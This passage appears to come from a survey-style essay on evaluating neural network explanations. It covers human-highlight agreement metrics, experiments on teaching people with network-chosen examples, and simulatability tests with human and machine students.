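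Cakmak and Thomaz provide some indirect evidence that others would agree. The workers who had trouble following the instructions all pointed to the third step, which involved the faces that were not angry, and Cakmak and Thomaz describe the first two steps as the most intuitive part. But nobody asked the workers whether they thought the strategy was a good one, and they could follow it without endorsing it. Their reports were also not very reliable, since 57 of the 80 said they had no problems with the instructions but only 17 followed them perfectly.

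Researchers could easily run a direct test by showing people several lessons for the same concept and asking which is best, similar to the forced choice on Doshi-Velez and Kim's list. They would need to do this only once per task, and could then score any number of networks without more human subjects. Until someone runs this test, a high score supports the narrower claim that the network found a strategy its designers consider sensible. That is still informative, because the designers never built the strategy into the training, and jointly trained networks did not find it.

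### Agreement with highlighted words

Researchers who study language models use a similar measure for explanations. For example, a model classifies a film review as negative and highlights the words that supposedly led to this classification, called a rationale. Human annotators mark the words they consider relevant, and researchers measure the overlap. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of the field, treats low overlap as a sign that an explanation is less interpretable, which applies the first definition to explanations.

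DeYoung and colleagues' *ERASER* (2019) provides the standard set of tests. One measure is intersection over union, the number of words that both the person and the model marked divided by the number that either marked. Suppose a person marks "plot is dull and predictable" and the model marks only "dull and predictable". They share three of five words, so the score is 0.6. If the score passes a set threshold, the highlight counts as a match. Token F1 gives credit word by word. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that the person also marked (three of three), with recall, the share of the person's words that the model also marked (three of five), and here it equals 0.75. For models that give every word a score, a third measure checks whether the words that people marked rank above the rest.

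The choice of formula can change which model looks better. *Why do you think that?* (2020) lists results on a set of film reviews for DeYoung and colleagues' model and an older model by Lei and colleagues, which was trained without human highlights. DeYoung and colleagues' model scored higher on the measure based on matching highlights, with 7.5 out of 100 against 1.2, but the older model scored higher on token F1, with 32.2 against 14.5. The older model also classified the reviews more accurately. Scores also depend on the type of text. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against evidence, DeYoung and colleagues' model scored 83.5 for matching highlights, although its classifications were only slightly more accurate than on the film reviews.

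The reference here has an advantage over the one in the teaching tasks because it comes from what people did with each text, not what researchers expected them to do. But DeYoung and colleagues point out that the human highlights are generally sufficient to justify a decision but do not always include everything relevant. A long review may contain several sentences that each show the writer hated the film. If the annotator marked one and the model another, the model loses points for a good rationale. The teaching measures are less strict, since either diagonal of a rectangle counts as correct, as does any suitable pair of photographs.

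Annotators also disagree with each other. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. For HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, three annotators per post reached only 0.46. Agreement was 0.84 for short film reviews and 0.64 for judgements of grammar, but in both cases two people checked highlights proposed by a language model, which may have made agreement easier. When annotators differ this much, a model cannot match all of them, and its score depends partly on whose highlights the researchers use.

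*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) deals with this by keeping the annotators' disagreement in the reference. Each word in a post gets a weight based on how many annotators marked it, and a model scores well if it gives more weight to the words that more people chose. Researchers could do the same for teaching by collecting lessons from many people and scoring a network by how common its choices are, though this would again reward it for copying what people do, including their habit of changing one feature at a time.

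Agreement with people can also conflict with an accurate account of the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares three kinds of highlights. The kind that did best on most measures had a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one aspect of faithfulness.

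## Interpretability as effectiveness at teaching people

Teaching effectiveness compares two groups of people. Both groups learn the same concepts from the same number of examples and take the same test, but one group sees the teacher network's examples and the other sees a comparison set. If $\bar{A}$ is a group's average test score, the measure is

$$\Delta = \bar{A}_{\text{teacher}} - \bar{A}_{\text{comparison}}$$

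The second group is necessary because a score alone is hard to interpret. People who get 76% of the answers right may have had a good teacher or an easy test. Even with a second group, $\Delta$ depends on the learners, the test and the comparison set as well as the network.

Milli and colleagues ran this comparison for two of their four tasks, the line lengths and the images with shared properties, always against random examples.

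### Lines with two typical lengths

For the first experiment, Milli and colleagues recruited 60 workers on Mechanical Turk. The test covered all ten possible concepts, each with two peaks drawn from five lengths (4, 8, 12, 16 and 20). For each concept, 30 workers saw two lines generated by the teacher network, and the other 30 saw two random lines.

Each subject then rated five test lines, with lengths from the same set, from one to five on how likely each was to belong to the concept. Two of the lines were very likely to belong and three were very unlikely. A subject got the concept right only if they rated both likely lines above three and all three unlikely lines at three or below. For example, if the peaks were at 8 and 16, a subject who rated the line of length 12 a four would get the concept wrong, even if the other four ratings were right.

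The group that saw the teacher's lines got 18% of the concepts right on average, compared with 8% for the group that saw random lines. The difference was highly significant (p < 0.001), but both scores are low. Someone who picked ratings at random would rate a line above three with probability 0.4, and would pass a concept with probability $0.4^2 \times 0.6^3$, or about 3.5%. Someone who knew that exactly two of the five lines belonged, but not which two, would pass 10% of the time by guessing, which is better than the group that saw random lines did.

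The teacher's lines raised the average from 0.8 concepts out of ten to 1.8. Scores varied more in the teacher group, with a standard deviation of 19% compared with 6% in the random group, and its best subject scored 70% compared with 20%. Since the teacher group's standard deviation was larger than its average, a few people probably learned a lot from the teacher's lines while many learned almost nothing. The group would still average about 16% without its best subject, so the result doesn't depend on one person.

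A learner who knew in advance that every concept had two narrow peaks at two of the five lengths would get nearly every concept right from the teacher's lines. From random lines she would get about 60%, because half the time both lines come from the same peak and she has to guess the other. The lessons contained enough information for much higher scores, but only for someone with this knowledge.

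Milli and colleagues suspect that many subjects assumed each concept had a single peak. After seeing lines of length 8 and 16, such a subject would think a line of length 12 was very likely to belong to the concept, and would fail.

This can't be the whole explanation. In four of the ten concepts the peaks are neighbours, such as 8 and 12, with no test length between them. A subject who accepted everything from the shorter example to the longer one, and nothing else, would pass all four and score 40%. The actual average was less than half of that, so people must have made other mistakes. They may not have known how far beyond the examples to accept lengths. Two lines at two different peaks don't show how far lengths usually stray from a peak, so a person who saw 8 and 12 could reasonably have accepted 4 or 16 too.

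### Images with shared properties

The second experiment had 80 subjects and ten concepts, five with one required property (such as "red") and five with two (such as "red circle"). For each concept, 40 subjects saw two images chosen by the teacher, and the other 40 saw two random images that fit the concept. All subjects then classified four new images, two of which fit the concept.

The teacher group classified 76% of the images correctly and the random group 71%, again with p < 0.001. Guessing would give 50%. Each subject classified 40 images, so the teacher's examples led to about two more correct answers per person.

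We can't easily say which experiment was more successful. The teacher group beat the random group by ten percentage points on lines and five on images. If we subtract the score expected from guessing, the teacher group did more than three times as well as the random group on lines, but only about a quarter better on images. The first ratio is so large mainly because the random group barely beat guessing. The scoring also differs, because one wrong rating in the line test makes the whole concept count as wrong, whereas each image is scored separately. If subjects had needed to classify all four images correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the image scores would have been about 33% for the teacher group and 25% for the random group.

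Random examples were also harder to beat in the image task. For concepts with one or two required properties, about a quarter of random pairs share only those properties, and so match the human-designed strategy by chance. The other pairs cause limited errors, because a learner who mistakes "red" for "red with a border" will misclassify only red images without a border.

According to Milli and colleagues, subjects also tended to give colour too much weight. This could mislead them, though the paper doesn't work through a case. Suppose the concept is "square" and the examples are a large red square without a border and a small blue one with a border. The colours differ, so colour should be irrelevant. But someone who expects colour to matter might settle on "red or blue squares" and reject a green one.

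### What the learner already believes

Milli and colleagues think these expectations are one reason people learned less than the student network did. The network had trained only on concepts of the right kind, while people came with their own ideas about which concepts were plausible.

Such a person may be reasoning perfectly well. Suppose she sees lines of length 8 and 16 and considers two explanations. One is a pair of narrow peaks at 8 and 16, each with a standard deviation of 1. The other is a single broad peak at 12, with a standard deviation of 4. If she treats the lines as random draws, Bayes' theorem gives

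$$\frac{P(\text{two peaks} \mid 8, 16)}{P(\text{one peak} \mid 8, 16)} \approx 11 \times \frac{P(\text{two peaks})}{P(\text{one peak})}$$

If she thought beforehand that the two explanations were equally plausible, she should now be about 92% sure that there are two peaks. If she instead thought a single peak was 20 times as plausible, the same lesson and the same reasoning should leave her only 35% sure.

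The comparison group doesn't cancel this effect, even if both groups start with the same beliefs. A learner who knows about the two narrow peaks would score nearly 100% with the teacher's lines and about 60% with random ones, so $\Delta$ is about 40 points. A learner who assumes a single peak, and accepts only lengths between the two examples, would score about 40% with the teacher's lines and 20% with random ones, so $\Delta$ is about 20 points. The network's value as a teacher is therefore about twice as high for the first learner, even though it gives both learners the same examples.

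This makes a low score ambiguous. Either the examples were poor, or they were good examples for someone with different expectations. An experimenter could raise the scores by telling subjects that each concept has two typical lengths, without changing the teacher at all. Whether that would be fair depends on the claim. If the claim is that people can understand the network's lessons without preparation, the hint gives away part of the answer. If the claim is only that the lessons make sense to people who know what kind of thing they are learning, the hint is a reasonable part of the instructions. Milli and colleagues leave open how to make sure that a person has the right model of the possible concepts. (What people believe about where the examples came from also matters, as Shafto and colleagues found with line lengths.)

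A teacher can also adapt to the learner. *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* assumes that people judge a new item by recalling only a few earlier ones, so an ambiguous training item can mislead them later. It computes the best training sets for two models of a learner, one with this limit and one without. People learned best from the sets computed for the limited learner, in which ambiguous items were less prominent.

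*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 480 people that varied a different kind of mismatch. Items from several classes were arranged on a grid, but their positions on the person's grid could differ from those on the machine teacher's. The teacher knew the class of every item and revealed one labelled example per class, and the person had to label the rest. An example from the middle of its class on the teacher's grid might sit among items of another class on the person's grid, leading the person to label its neighbours wrongly.

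People generally did better when the two grids were more similar. Sucholutsky and colleagues call this similarity representational alignment, meaning how closely two learners agree on which items are alike. They estimated that a teacher with no labeling errors and an alignment of 0.3 would produce about the same results as one with 40% errors and an alignment of 0.8. A teacher's knowledge was therefore a poor guide to how much people learned from it.

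The pattern was less clear when each class filled a column of the grid. Many participants didn't label items by their nearest example, and several instead tiled the grid in various ways. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that people have a strong prior against classes shaped like columns. If so, this is the same problem as with the single peak, in a task unrelated to line lengths.

### What Milli and colleagues did not test on people

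No participants saw the jointly trained teacher's examples. It seems very likely that people would have learned little from them, since in a private code a blue square can stand for "red". But the experiments don't test this, so they don't show that best-response training made the lessons useful to people. Showing that would require evidence that people learn more from the best-response teacher than from the jointly trained one.

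No group saw the human-designed strategy either, though such a group would have helped explain the low scores in the line task. If another 30 workers had seen one line exactly at each peak and also scored about 18%, the teacher network would be doing about as well as the human-designed strategy, and the low scores would be due to the learners' expectations or the strict scoring. If they had scored 50%, the network's small deviations from the peaks would matter a great deal. Both outcomes are compatible with the published results, but the first seems more plausible because the teacher's lines were close to the peaks.

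The teacher was not tested on people for the rectangles or the animal categories. The untested tasks include the one with the best result on the first measure, the broader animal categories, where the teacher matched the human-designed strategy perfectly. People already know a lot about apes and parrots, which could make them better learners than the line task suggests, or could lead them to rely on categories that ImageNet doesn't use.

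The remaining result is an advantage over random examples on two artificial tasks. The only claim about the human subjects in OpenAI's summary is that they guessed the correct concept more often with the teacher network's examples than with random ones. This result is useful, because random examples at least belong to the concept, and a teacher network could easily have done worse.

### Separating the choice of examples from the explanation

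Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, used a design with more comparison groups. They taught people to recognise five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina in eye scans, and three handwritten Chinese characters. For each of 20 teaching images, learners guessed the category and then saw the right answer. They were then tested on another 20 randomly chosen images, without feedback. The learners were Mechanical Turk workers, about 40 for each combination of teaching method and set of categories.

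Two of the four teaching methods used random images, and the other two used images chosen by an algorithm. Within each pair, one method gave learners only the correct label as feedback, and the other added a heatmap as an explanation. The heatmap came from a network trained to classify the images and highlighted the regions that had led the network to the correct category. On a picture of a queen butterfly, for instance, it highlighted the white spots on the wings, which naturalists also use to identify the species.

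STRICT, the algorithm that chose images without heatmaps, uses a simple model in which a learner holds one rule for sorting the images and keeps it as long as it gives the right answers. After a mistake, she switches at random to another rule, and is less likely to pick rules that the earlier images contradicted. STRICT picks the images that should reduce her expected errors the most. It tended to choose odd images, so Mac Aodha and colleagues' own algorithm, EXPLAIN, also favours images that are typical of their category and have clear heatmaps.

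| Teaching method | Butterflies | Eye scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, label only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random images, heatmap | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| STRICT, label only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| EXPLAIN, heatmap | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |
| Guessing | 20% | 33% | 33% |

The first two rows differ only in the heatmap, which added about two points for butterflies and between 11 and 12 for the other two subjects. Choosing the images with STRICT instead of at random made no difference for butterflies, but added almost 14 points for eye scans and five for Chinese characters. EXPLAIN adds heatmaps and also chooses different images from STRICT. No group saw its images without the heatmaps, so we can't tell how much of its eight-point lead over STRICT on eye scans came from them.

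Small gaps in test scores may mean little. In the butterfly results, EXPLAIN beat random images with labels by about three points, which is less than one image out of the 20 in the test.

EXPLAIN's failure on Chinese characters is probably the most informative result. Learners did slightly worse with it than with random images and no explanation. The fourth teaching image belonged to the same category as the third but looked very different, and the vast majority of learners got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues think this may have confused people about that character for the rest of the session. Everyone taught by EXPLAIN saw the same sequence, so one bad choice affected the whole group, while the random methods gave each learner a different sequence.

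They suspected that the algorithm's measure of similarity between characters didn't match people's perception, so they asked 51 workers to group the characters by appearance. They turned the groupings into 414,160 judgements of the form "A is more like B than C" and built a new map of similarity from them. They also scored the clarity of the heatmaps by hand. With these changes, EXPLAIN's learners scored 65.4%, the best result for Chinese characters and 19 points higher than before.

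This fits well with what Sucholutsky and colleagues found about alignment. But EXPLAIN got both a new map and better clarity scores, and STRICT, which also got the new map but doesn't use the clarity scores, improved only from 51.9% to 53.1%. EXPLAIN may have gained mostly from the better clarity scores, or the map may have mattered more for EXPLAIN because EXPLAIN also uses it to find typical images.

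Explanations don't always help people learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports a preregistered trial in which people learned to find a fault, such as a clog in a system of water pipes, by choosing informative places to measure. One group worked out the strategy alone, another read explanations produced by a pipeline with a language model, and a third read short explanations written by experts. The machine-generated explanations did not help people choose more informative measurements or transfer what they had learned to other problems.

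### Pictures altered for the learner

A network can also change examples instead of only choosing them. Tiny changes to an image that mean nothing to a person can often sway a network, so *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used networks trained to resist such changes. Making one of these networks more confident of the right category usually takes changes that people can see and make sense of. In images of one moth species, for example, the alteration enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings.

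Talbot and colleagues taught people to tell apart four species of moth or four kinds of skin lesion. Each person classified 128 training images with feedback, then 40 randomly chosen, unaltered images without feedback. With ordinary training, people got 47% of the moths and 38% of the lesions right, compared with 25% for guessing. With the full method, in which the network picked easier images early on and altered them, people got 60% and 47% right. Most groups had only about 30 people.

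They also tested the parts separately. Altering the images without selecting them gave 58% for moths and 45% for lesions. Selecting easier images and showing them in order of increasing difficulty, without altering them, gave 49% and 44%, and for moths the gain was not significant. Shuffling the same easy images gave 58% and 45%, so the easy-to-hard order did not help, and for moths it was significantly worse. The full method scored highest, but not significantly higher than altered images alone or shuffled easy images.

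The test on unaltered images matters because someone trained on exaggerated wing spots might learn to recognise only exaggerated ones, and a test on altered images would not reveal this. Talbot and colleagues also warn that strong alterations made benign moles look like smooth, uniform blobs. This brings out a real difference from melanoma but hides how varied benign moles are, so a learner could do well on average and still be unprepared for an unusual mole.

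### Examples chosen by people

*Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a machine's examples with ones that people had chosen for the same lesson, which none of the experiments above did. Each concept was a set of three motifs, and each motif was a pattern of two or three beads in two colours. A teacher had to convey all three motifs by making one ten-bead necklace that contained them.

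First, 151 people made such necklaces, with a bonus that depended on how well others learned from them. Then 295 learners each saw six necklaces made by these people, six picked by a model and six picked at random from all those that contained the motifs. The necklaces came in mixed order, and learners didn't know where each one came from. The model used the same two rules as Shafto and colleagues' model of a helpful teacher. Having every learner see all three kinds reduces the influence of differences between learners on the comparison.

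After each necklace, learners wrote down the three motifs and then made two new necklaces that should contain them. They named more motifs correctly with the model's necklaces than with random ones, and more still with necklaces made by people. In the second task, people's necklaces again worked best, but the model's were not significantly better than random. So whether the model counts as an effective teacher depends on the test. Milli and colleagues used only one test per task, so we can't tell whether their results would also have depended on the test.

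People seem to have expected learners to read from left to right, which the model may have missed. For example, if 0 and 1 stand for the two colours and the motifs are 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make the necklace 0010010100. The motifs appear one after another from the left, and the last two beads are filler. The model rated 1000000101 higher, which has 100 and 101 at opposite ends and 00 somewhere in between. When Ham and colleagues added the left-to-right expectation to the model, it predicted the human teachers' choices better, though they did not test the improved model's necklaces on learners.

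The model might also have taught better if it had always picked the necklace it rated most helpful. Ham and colleagues set its preference for helpful necklaces to match the human teachers' choices, so it sometimes picked ones it rated lower. The task was also hard for everyone, and learners named only about one of the three motifs on average. But even an ideal learner who treated the necklaces as random would have named only about 1.2, so a single necklace left little room for a higher score.

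## Teaching someone to predict a model as a test of its explanations

In the teaching experiments, a good score means that people learned something about moths, necklaces or line lengths, but not necessarily anything about the network that taught them. Someone could learn "red" from a teacher network without being able to predict which images it would show for "square".

Knowing the subject and knowing the model can even lead to opposite answers. The model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. A doctor who had never studied the model would probably expect the reverse and predict its output wrongly, while someone who knew the model well and no medicine would get it right. Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, usually compared with and without an explanation. (Forward simulation, from Doshi-Velez and Kim's list, is one way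 to test it.)

People can do well on a test of predicting a model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. If a network classifies 93.5% of film reviews correctly, anyone who judges every review correctly will match the network 93.5% of the time. An experimenter can prevent this by including many of the network's mistakes in the test.

### Predicting a model before and after an explanation

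Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced their tests so that the model was wrong half the time. One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to predict from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and lists the features with the most weight.
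- Anchor gives a rule, such as "the sentence contains this word", under which the prediction rarely changes.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that end in a different prediction.
- Prototype shows a similar case on which the model bases its prediction.
- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, people studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted its output on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input with its correct label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an edited version. They did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original prediction.

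The subjects were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and the analysis covers 39 tests with 2,166 responses. Before seeing the explanations, people predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to their accuracy, with the same responses grouped by task and by test.

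| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's for incomes and Prototype's in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Even these two may be due to chance, because with 20 comparisons at the 5% level we would expect about one significant result if no explanation helped. But the study could also easily have missed a real gain of five points, because its margins of error were between 8 and 13 points either way.

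One of the failures shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. It rated an edited version, with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed, as negative. Anchor's rule was that sentences with "bittersweet" are positive, which doesn't help predict the rating of a sentence without that word. After people had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

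People also rated, from one to seven, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings, although Composite didn't clearly improve people's predictions. In the counterfactual test for reviews, a rating of five rather than four went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal point out that this doesn't prove ratings and accuracy are unrelated. But it is a reason not to rely on opinions alone, including in an experiment that asks people which of several lessons is best.

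Earlier studies had also been discouraging. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about pictures.

### A student that has to manage without explanations

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, suspected that 16 or 32 examples were too few for people to learn how a model behaves. They designed a test in which the student can be a network and learn from thousands of examples. The "teacher" in this test produces the outputs that the student must predict but, unlike the teacher networks of Milli and colleagues, doesn't choose the examples.

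Pruthi and colleagues compare the situation to applying to graduate school. An applicant can study past applications and the committee's decisions, and try to predict future decisions. If the committee also gave its reasons, she should predict better, unless the reason was always that there were too many applications. The test works like this:

1. The teacher gives its output $f_T(x)$ for each of $n$ inputs $x$, whether or not the output is correct.
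2. One student learns from the inputs and outputs alone, a dataset called $\hat D$.
3. Another student of the same design learns from the same inputs and outputs together with an explanation of each output, a dataset called $\hat E$.
4. Both students predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs, without any explanations.

A student $f_S$ gets the score

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\right]$$

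The bracket equals 1 if the student's prediction matches the teacher's output and 0 if it doesn't, so $A$ is the share of matching predictions. The value of the explanations is the difference between the two students:

$$A(f_{S,\hat E}, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat D}, f_T)$$

This has the same form as teaching effectiveness, except that the student has to agree with the teacher instead of getting the concept right.

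A student network also needs a way to use an explanation, and Pruthi and colleagues tried two. In attention regularisation, training pushes the student to give more weight to the words that the explanation highlights. In multitask learning, the student learns to highlight those words itself as well as predict the output.

In one experiment, people labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported their labels. A student model trained on 600 reviews matched 75.5% of the human labels without the highlights and 81.5% when it also learned from them through attention regularisation. Without highlights, it needed 1,200 reviews to reach 81.1%, so adding the highlights helped about as much as doubling the number of reviews.

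With multitask learning, however, the student scored 75.2% on the same 600 reviews with the same highlights, slightly worse than without the highlights. An explanation's value in this test therefore depends on both its content and how the student uses it.

The teachers here were people, so predicting the teacher and learning to judge reviews were the same task. In another experiment, the teacher was a network that classified 93.5% of reviews correctly, and seven methods each highlighted the 10% of words that supposedly most affected its classification. After 1,000 reviews, one student matched the teacher 91.5% of the time without highlights, 93.9% with highlights based on the teacher's own attention weights, and 91.3% with LIME's highlights. Attention was also the best method for most of the other students.

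This experiment does not fully separate learning the subject from learning the model either. Pruthi and colleagues did not add extra mistakes to the test reviews, so a student that only got better at judging reviews would also have matched the teacher more often.

### Leaked answers and copied weights

The student can't have the explanations in the last step, the test, because they can give away the answer. Suppose the teacher highlights the first few words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. A student that still sees these highlights during the test can tell the output from their position, without reading the review. The highlights would then get a perfect score without explaining anything.

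Honest explanations can leak the model's output too. The LIME explanations in Hase and Bansal's study included the model's predicted output, so a person who saw one for a test input could have copied it. Their forward test avoided this by giving people no explanations for the test inputs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* mentions a study in which people guessed a model's output from the explanation alone, and in which some kinds of explanation proved useful. This result is hard to interpret, because explanations that leaked the output would also have helped people guess it.

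The highlighting code should not help the student once the explanations are gone, because it only repeats outputs the student already has. When Pruthi and colleagues tested it, it lowered one student's score after 1,000 reviews from 91.5% to 82.8%. They conclude that trivial explanations don't beat the control.

An exception was a student without an attention mechanism, which scored 71.1% after 4,000 reviews with no highlights, 75.8% with random ones and 77.4% with the code. The best real explanations raised its score to 79.5%, so random highlights alone produced more than half of their gain. Perhaps the extra task of marking words helped this student, whatever the words were. The effect had nearly vanished at 8,000 reviews.

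Some researchers still provide the explanations during the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a network to predict another model and also gives the network highlighted words for the new inputs. The paper acknowledges that written explanations could leak the answer, but argues that highlighted words contain no additional information. This argument doesn't rule out a leak, because the code above consists entirely of highlighted words.

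Removing the explanations does not prevent every kind of cheating. The teacher could send the student all of its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. A student of the same design could copy them and match the teacher every time, giving $A = 1$. A person given the same millions of numbers would learn nothing about how the teacher judges a review.

When the student is a network, a list of weights may be the best explanation, even if people can't understand it. Pruthi and colleagues address this by allowing only formats that people can understand, such as highlighted words, and by including students whose design differs from the teacher's. This is sensible, but researchers then decide whether an explanation is comprehensible before the test begins, and the score comes entirely from networks.

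### Whether machine students can replace people

Networks are cheaper to use than people, don't tire, and have no preconceptions about films. Pruthi and colleagues add that people's preconceptions may make them worse at predicting a model. But if explanations are meant to help people, leaving out those preconceptions removes part of what the test should measure. We saw the same problem with line lengths, where the student network had information about what kind of concept to expect and people did not.

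Pruthi and colleagues also ran their test on 30 crowdworkers. Each worker got 60 reviews, 40 of them with highlights that explained the model's predictions, and had to guess the model's output on the other 20. The workers who had seen random highlights guessed 75% correctly, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME, although attention had ranked first in the test with networks.

None of these differences was significant, and with ten people per group, only a very large difference would have been. The study therefore fails to confirm the ranking found with networks, but it doesn't show that people learn better from random highlights. The two experiments also differed in ways other than the kind of student. People learned from 40 reviews and networks from at least 1,000, and the model had misclassified half of the reviews given to people but only about 6.5% of those given to networks.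 The human experiment also had no group without highlights.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared networks with people more closely. They trained the networks on the same information that people would see in a study, then tested both on the same kinds of question. In one task, the question was whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In another, it was whether some people's real ages had been replaced with an average in the model's training data. Each group had 20 people. SHAP and GAM are two other ways to show how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

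| Explanation | Rising output: networks | Rising output: people | Data error: networks | Data error: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The large gaps carried over from networks to people. LIME was clearly best for the first question, and SHAP and GAM were clearly better for the second. The accuracy levels and the small gaps did not carry over. On the first question, networks with SHAP scored slightly higher than networks with no explanation, while people with SHAP scored slightly lower than people without it, though not significantly.

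Both the networks and the people had the explanations when they answered, so these tests measure whether someone can find the answer in an explanation. That is reasonable if people will also have the explanation in real use. A network can do much better than people on these tests because it only needs to find a reliable pattern in the numbers. Chen and colleagues recommend using networks to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the people.

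### Language models as predictors

A language model can serve as the student without special training. Researchers can describe the task in words, add an explanation and ask it to predict another model's answer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran this test with 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) answered both questions. A fourth, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

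| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| A justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The influential evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
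| The most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

These gains are much larger than most of those in Hase and Bansal's study, but a large part of them seems to come from information about the passage. Hong and Roth checked this by giving the predictor one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points for predicting those of the other two models.

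That comparison changes both the model being predicted and the source of the reasoning. For predictions of Llama alone, Llama's own reasoning added 24.0 points, Qwen's added 22.8 and Mistral's added 19.0. A model's own reasoning always helped most, but another model's reasoning provided 79% to 98% of the same gain.

In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor gave a date. The model's reasoning stated that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and after seeing it the predictor changed its answer to "not answerable", which was also the model's answer. The fact that helped the predictor was about the passage, and anyone who had read the passage could have supplied it.

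The predictor may not have been able to read the passage. Hong and Roth's formal description lists the passage among the predictor's inputs, but the prompts they print contain only the questions, the answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, an explanation that quotes the passage also gives the predictor some of the missing text. This would help explain why even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points for Llama. It can't explain all the results, because the reworded evidence contained much of the same information and added very little.

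The results also depend on the predictor. When another language model, DeepSeek-R1, replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor, Llama's reasoning still added 17.9 points, but the most influential sentence added only 3.9 instead of 16.9. The two predictors gave the same answer just 29% of the time when they were given that sentence.

Hong and Roth also ran a version of Pruthi and colleagues' test on the same models. They trained a smaller network to imitate each model's answers, with or without its explanations, and tested it on new questions without explanations. Training on Llama's reasoning added 15.3 points, but training on Mistral's reasoning added only 3.3, less than the 4.3 added by training on Mistral's justifications. The three types of explanation built from fixed templates (sentence, word, and both) had almost no effect on exact matches or slightly reduced them.

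For each kind of explanation, Hong and Roth calculated how well the two tests agreed on the ranking of the gains. Agreement was strongest for step-by-step reasoning, while the correlations for the template explanations were weak or negative. Each correlation seems to rest on six values, from three models and two related measures of accuracy, and many of the gains in the second test were close to zero, so the exact correlations mean little. The difference in the size of the gains is more convincing. Sentences that added 10 to 17 points when the predictor could read them added nothing when a student had to learn from them.

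### When the predictor solves the task itself

A language model may also answer the question on its own, without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how classifiers would label texts, such as whether a short biography belongs to a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts. Given only the class names, with no examples or explanations, the language models still correctly predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets.

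Always giving the correct label would score only 50%, so a score of 70% means that the predictor reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Presumably some texts mislead both models in the same way. People may also be misled by the same reviews as a model, so they could score above 50% without having learned anything about it, even on a test balanced for its mistakes. This makes it hard to tell how much Pruthi and colleagues' crowdworkers had learned about the model when they guessed 68% to 75% correctly.

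Explanations changed the predictions only a little, and the clearest gains came on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. Explicitly asking the predictors to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

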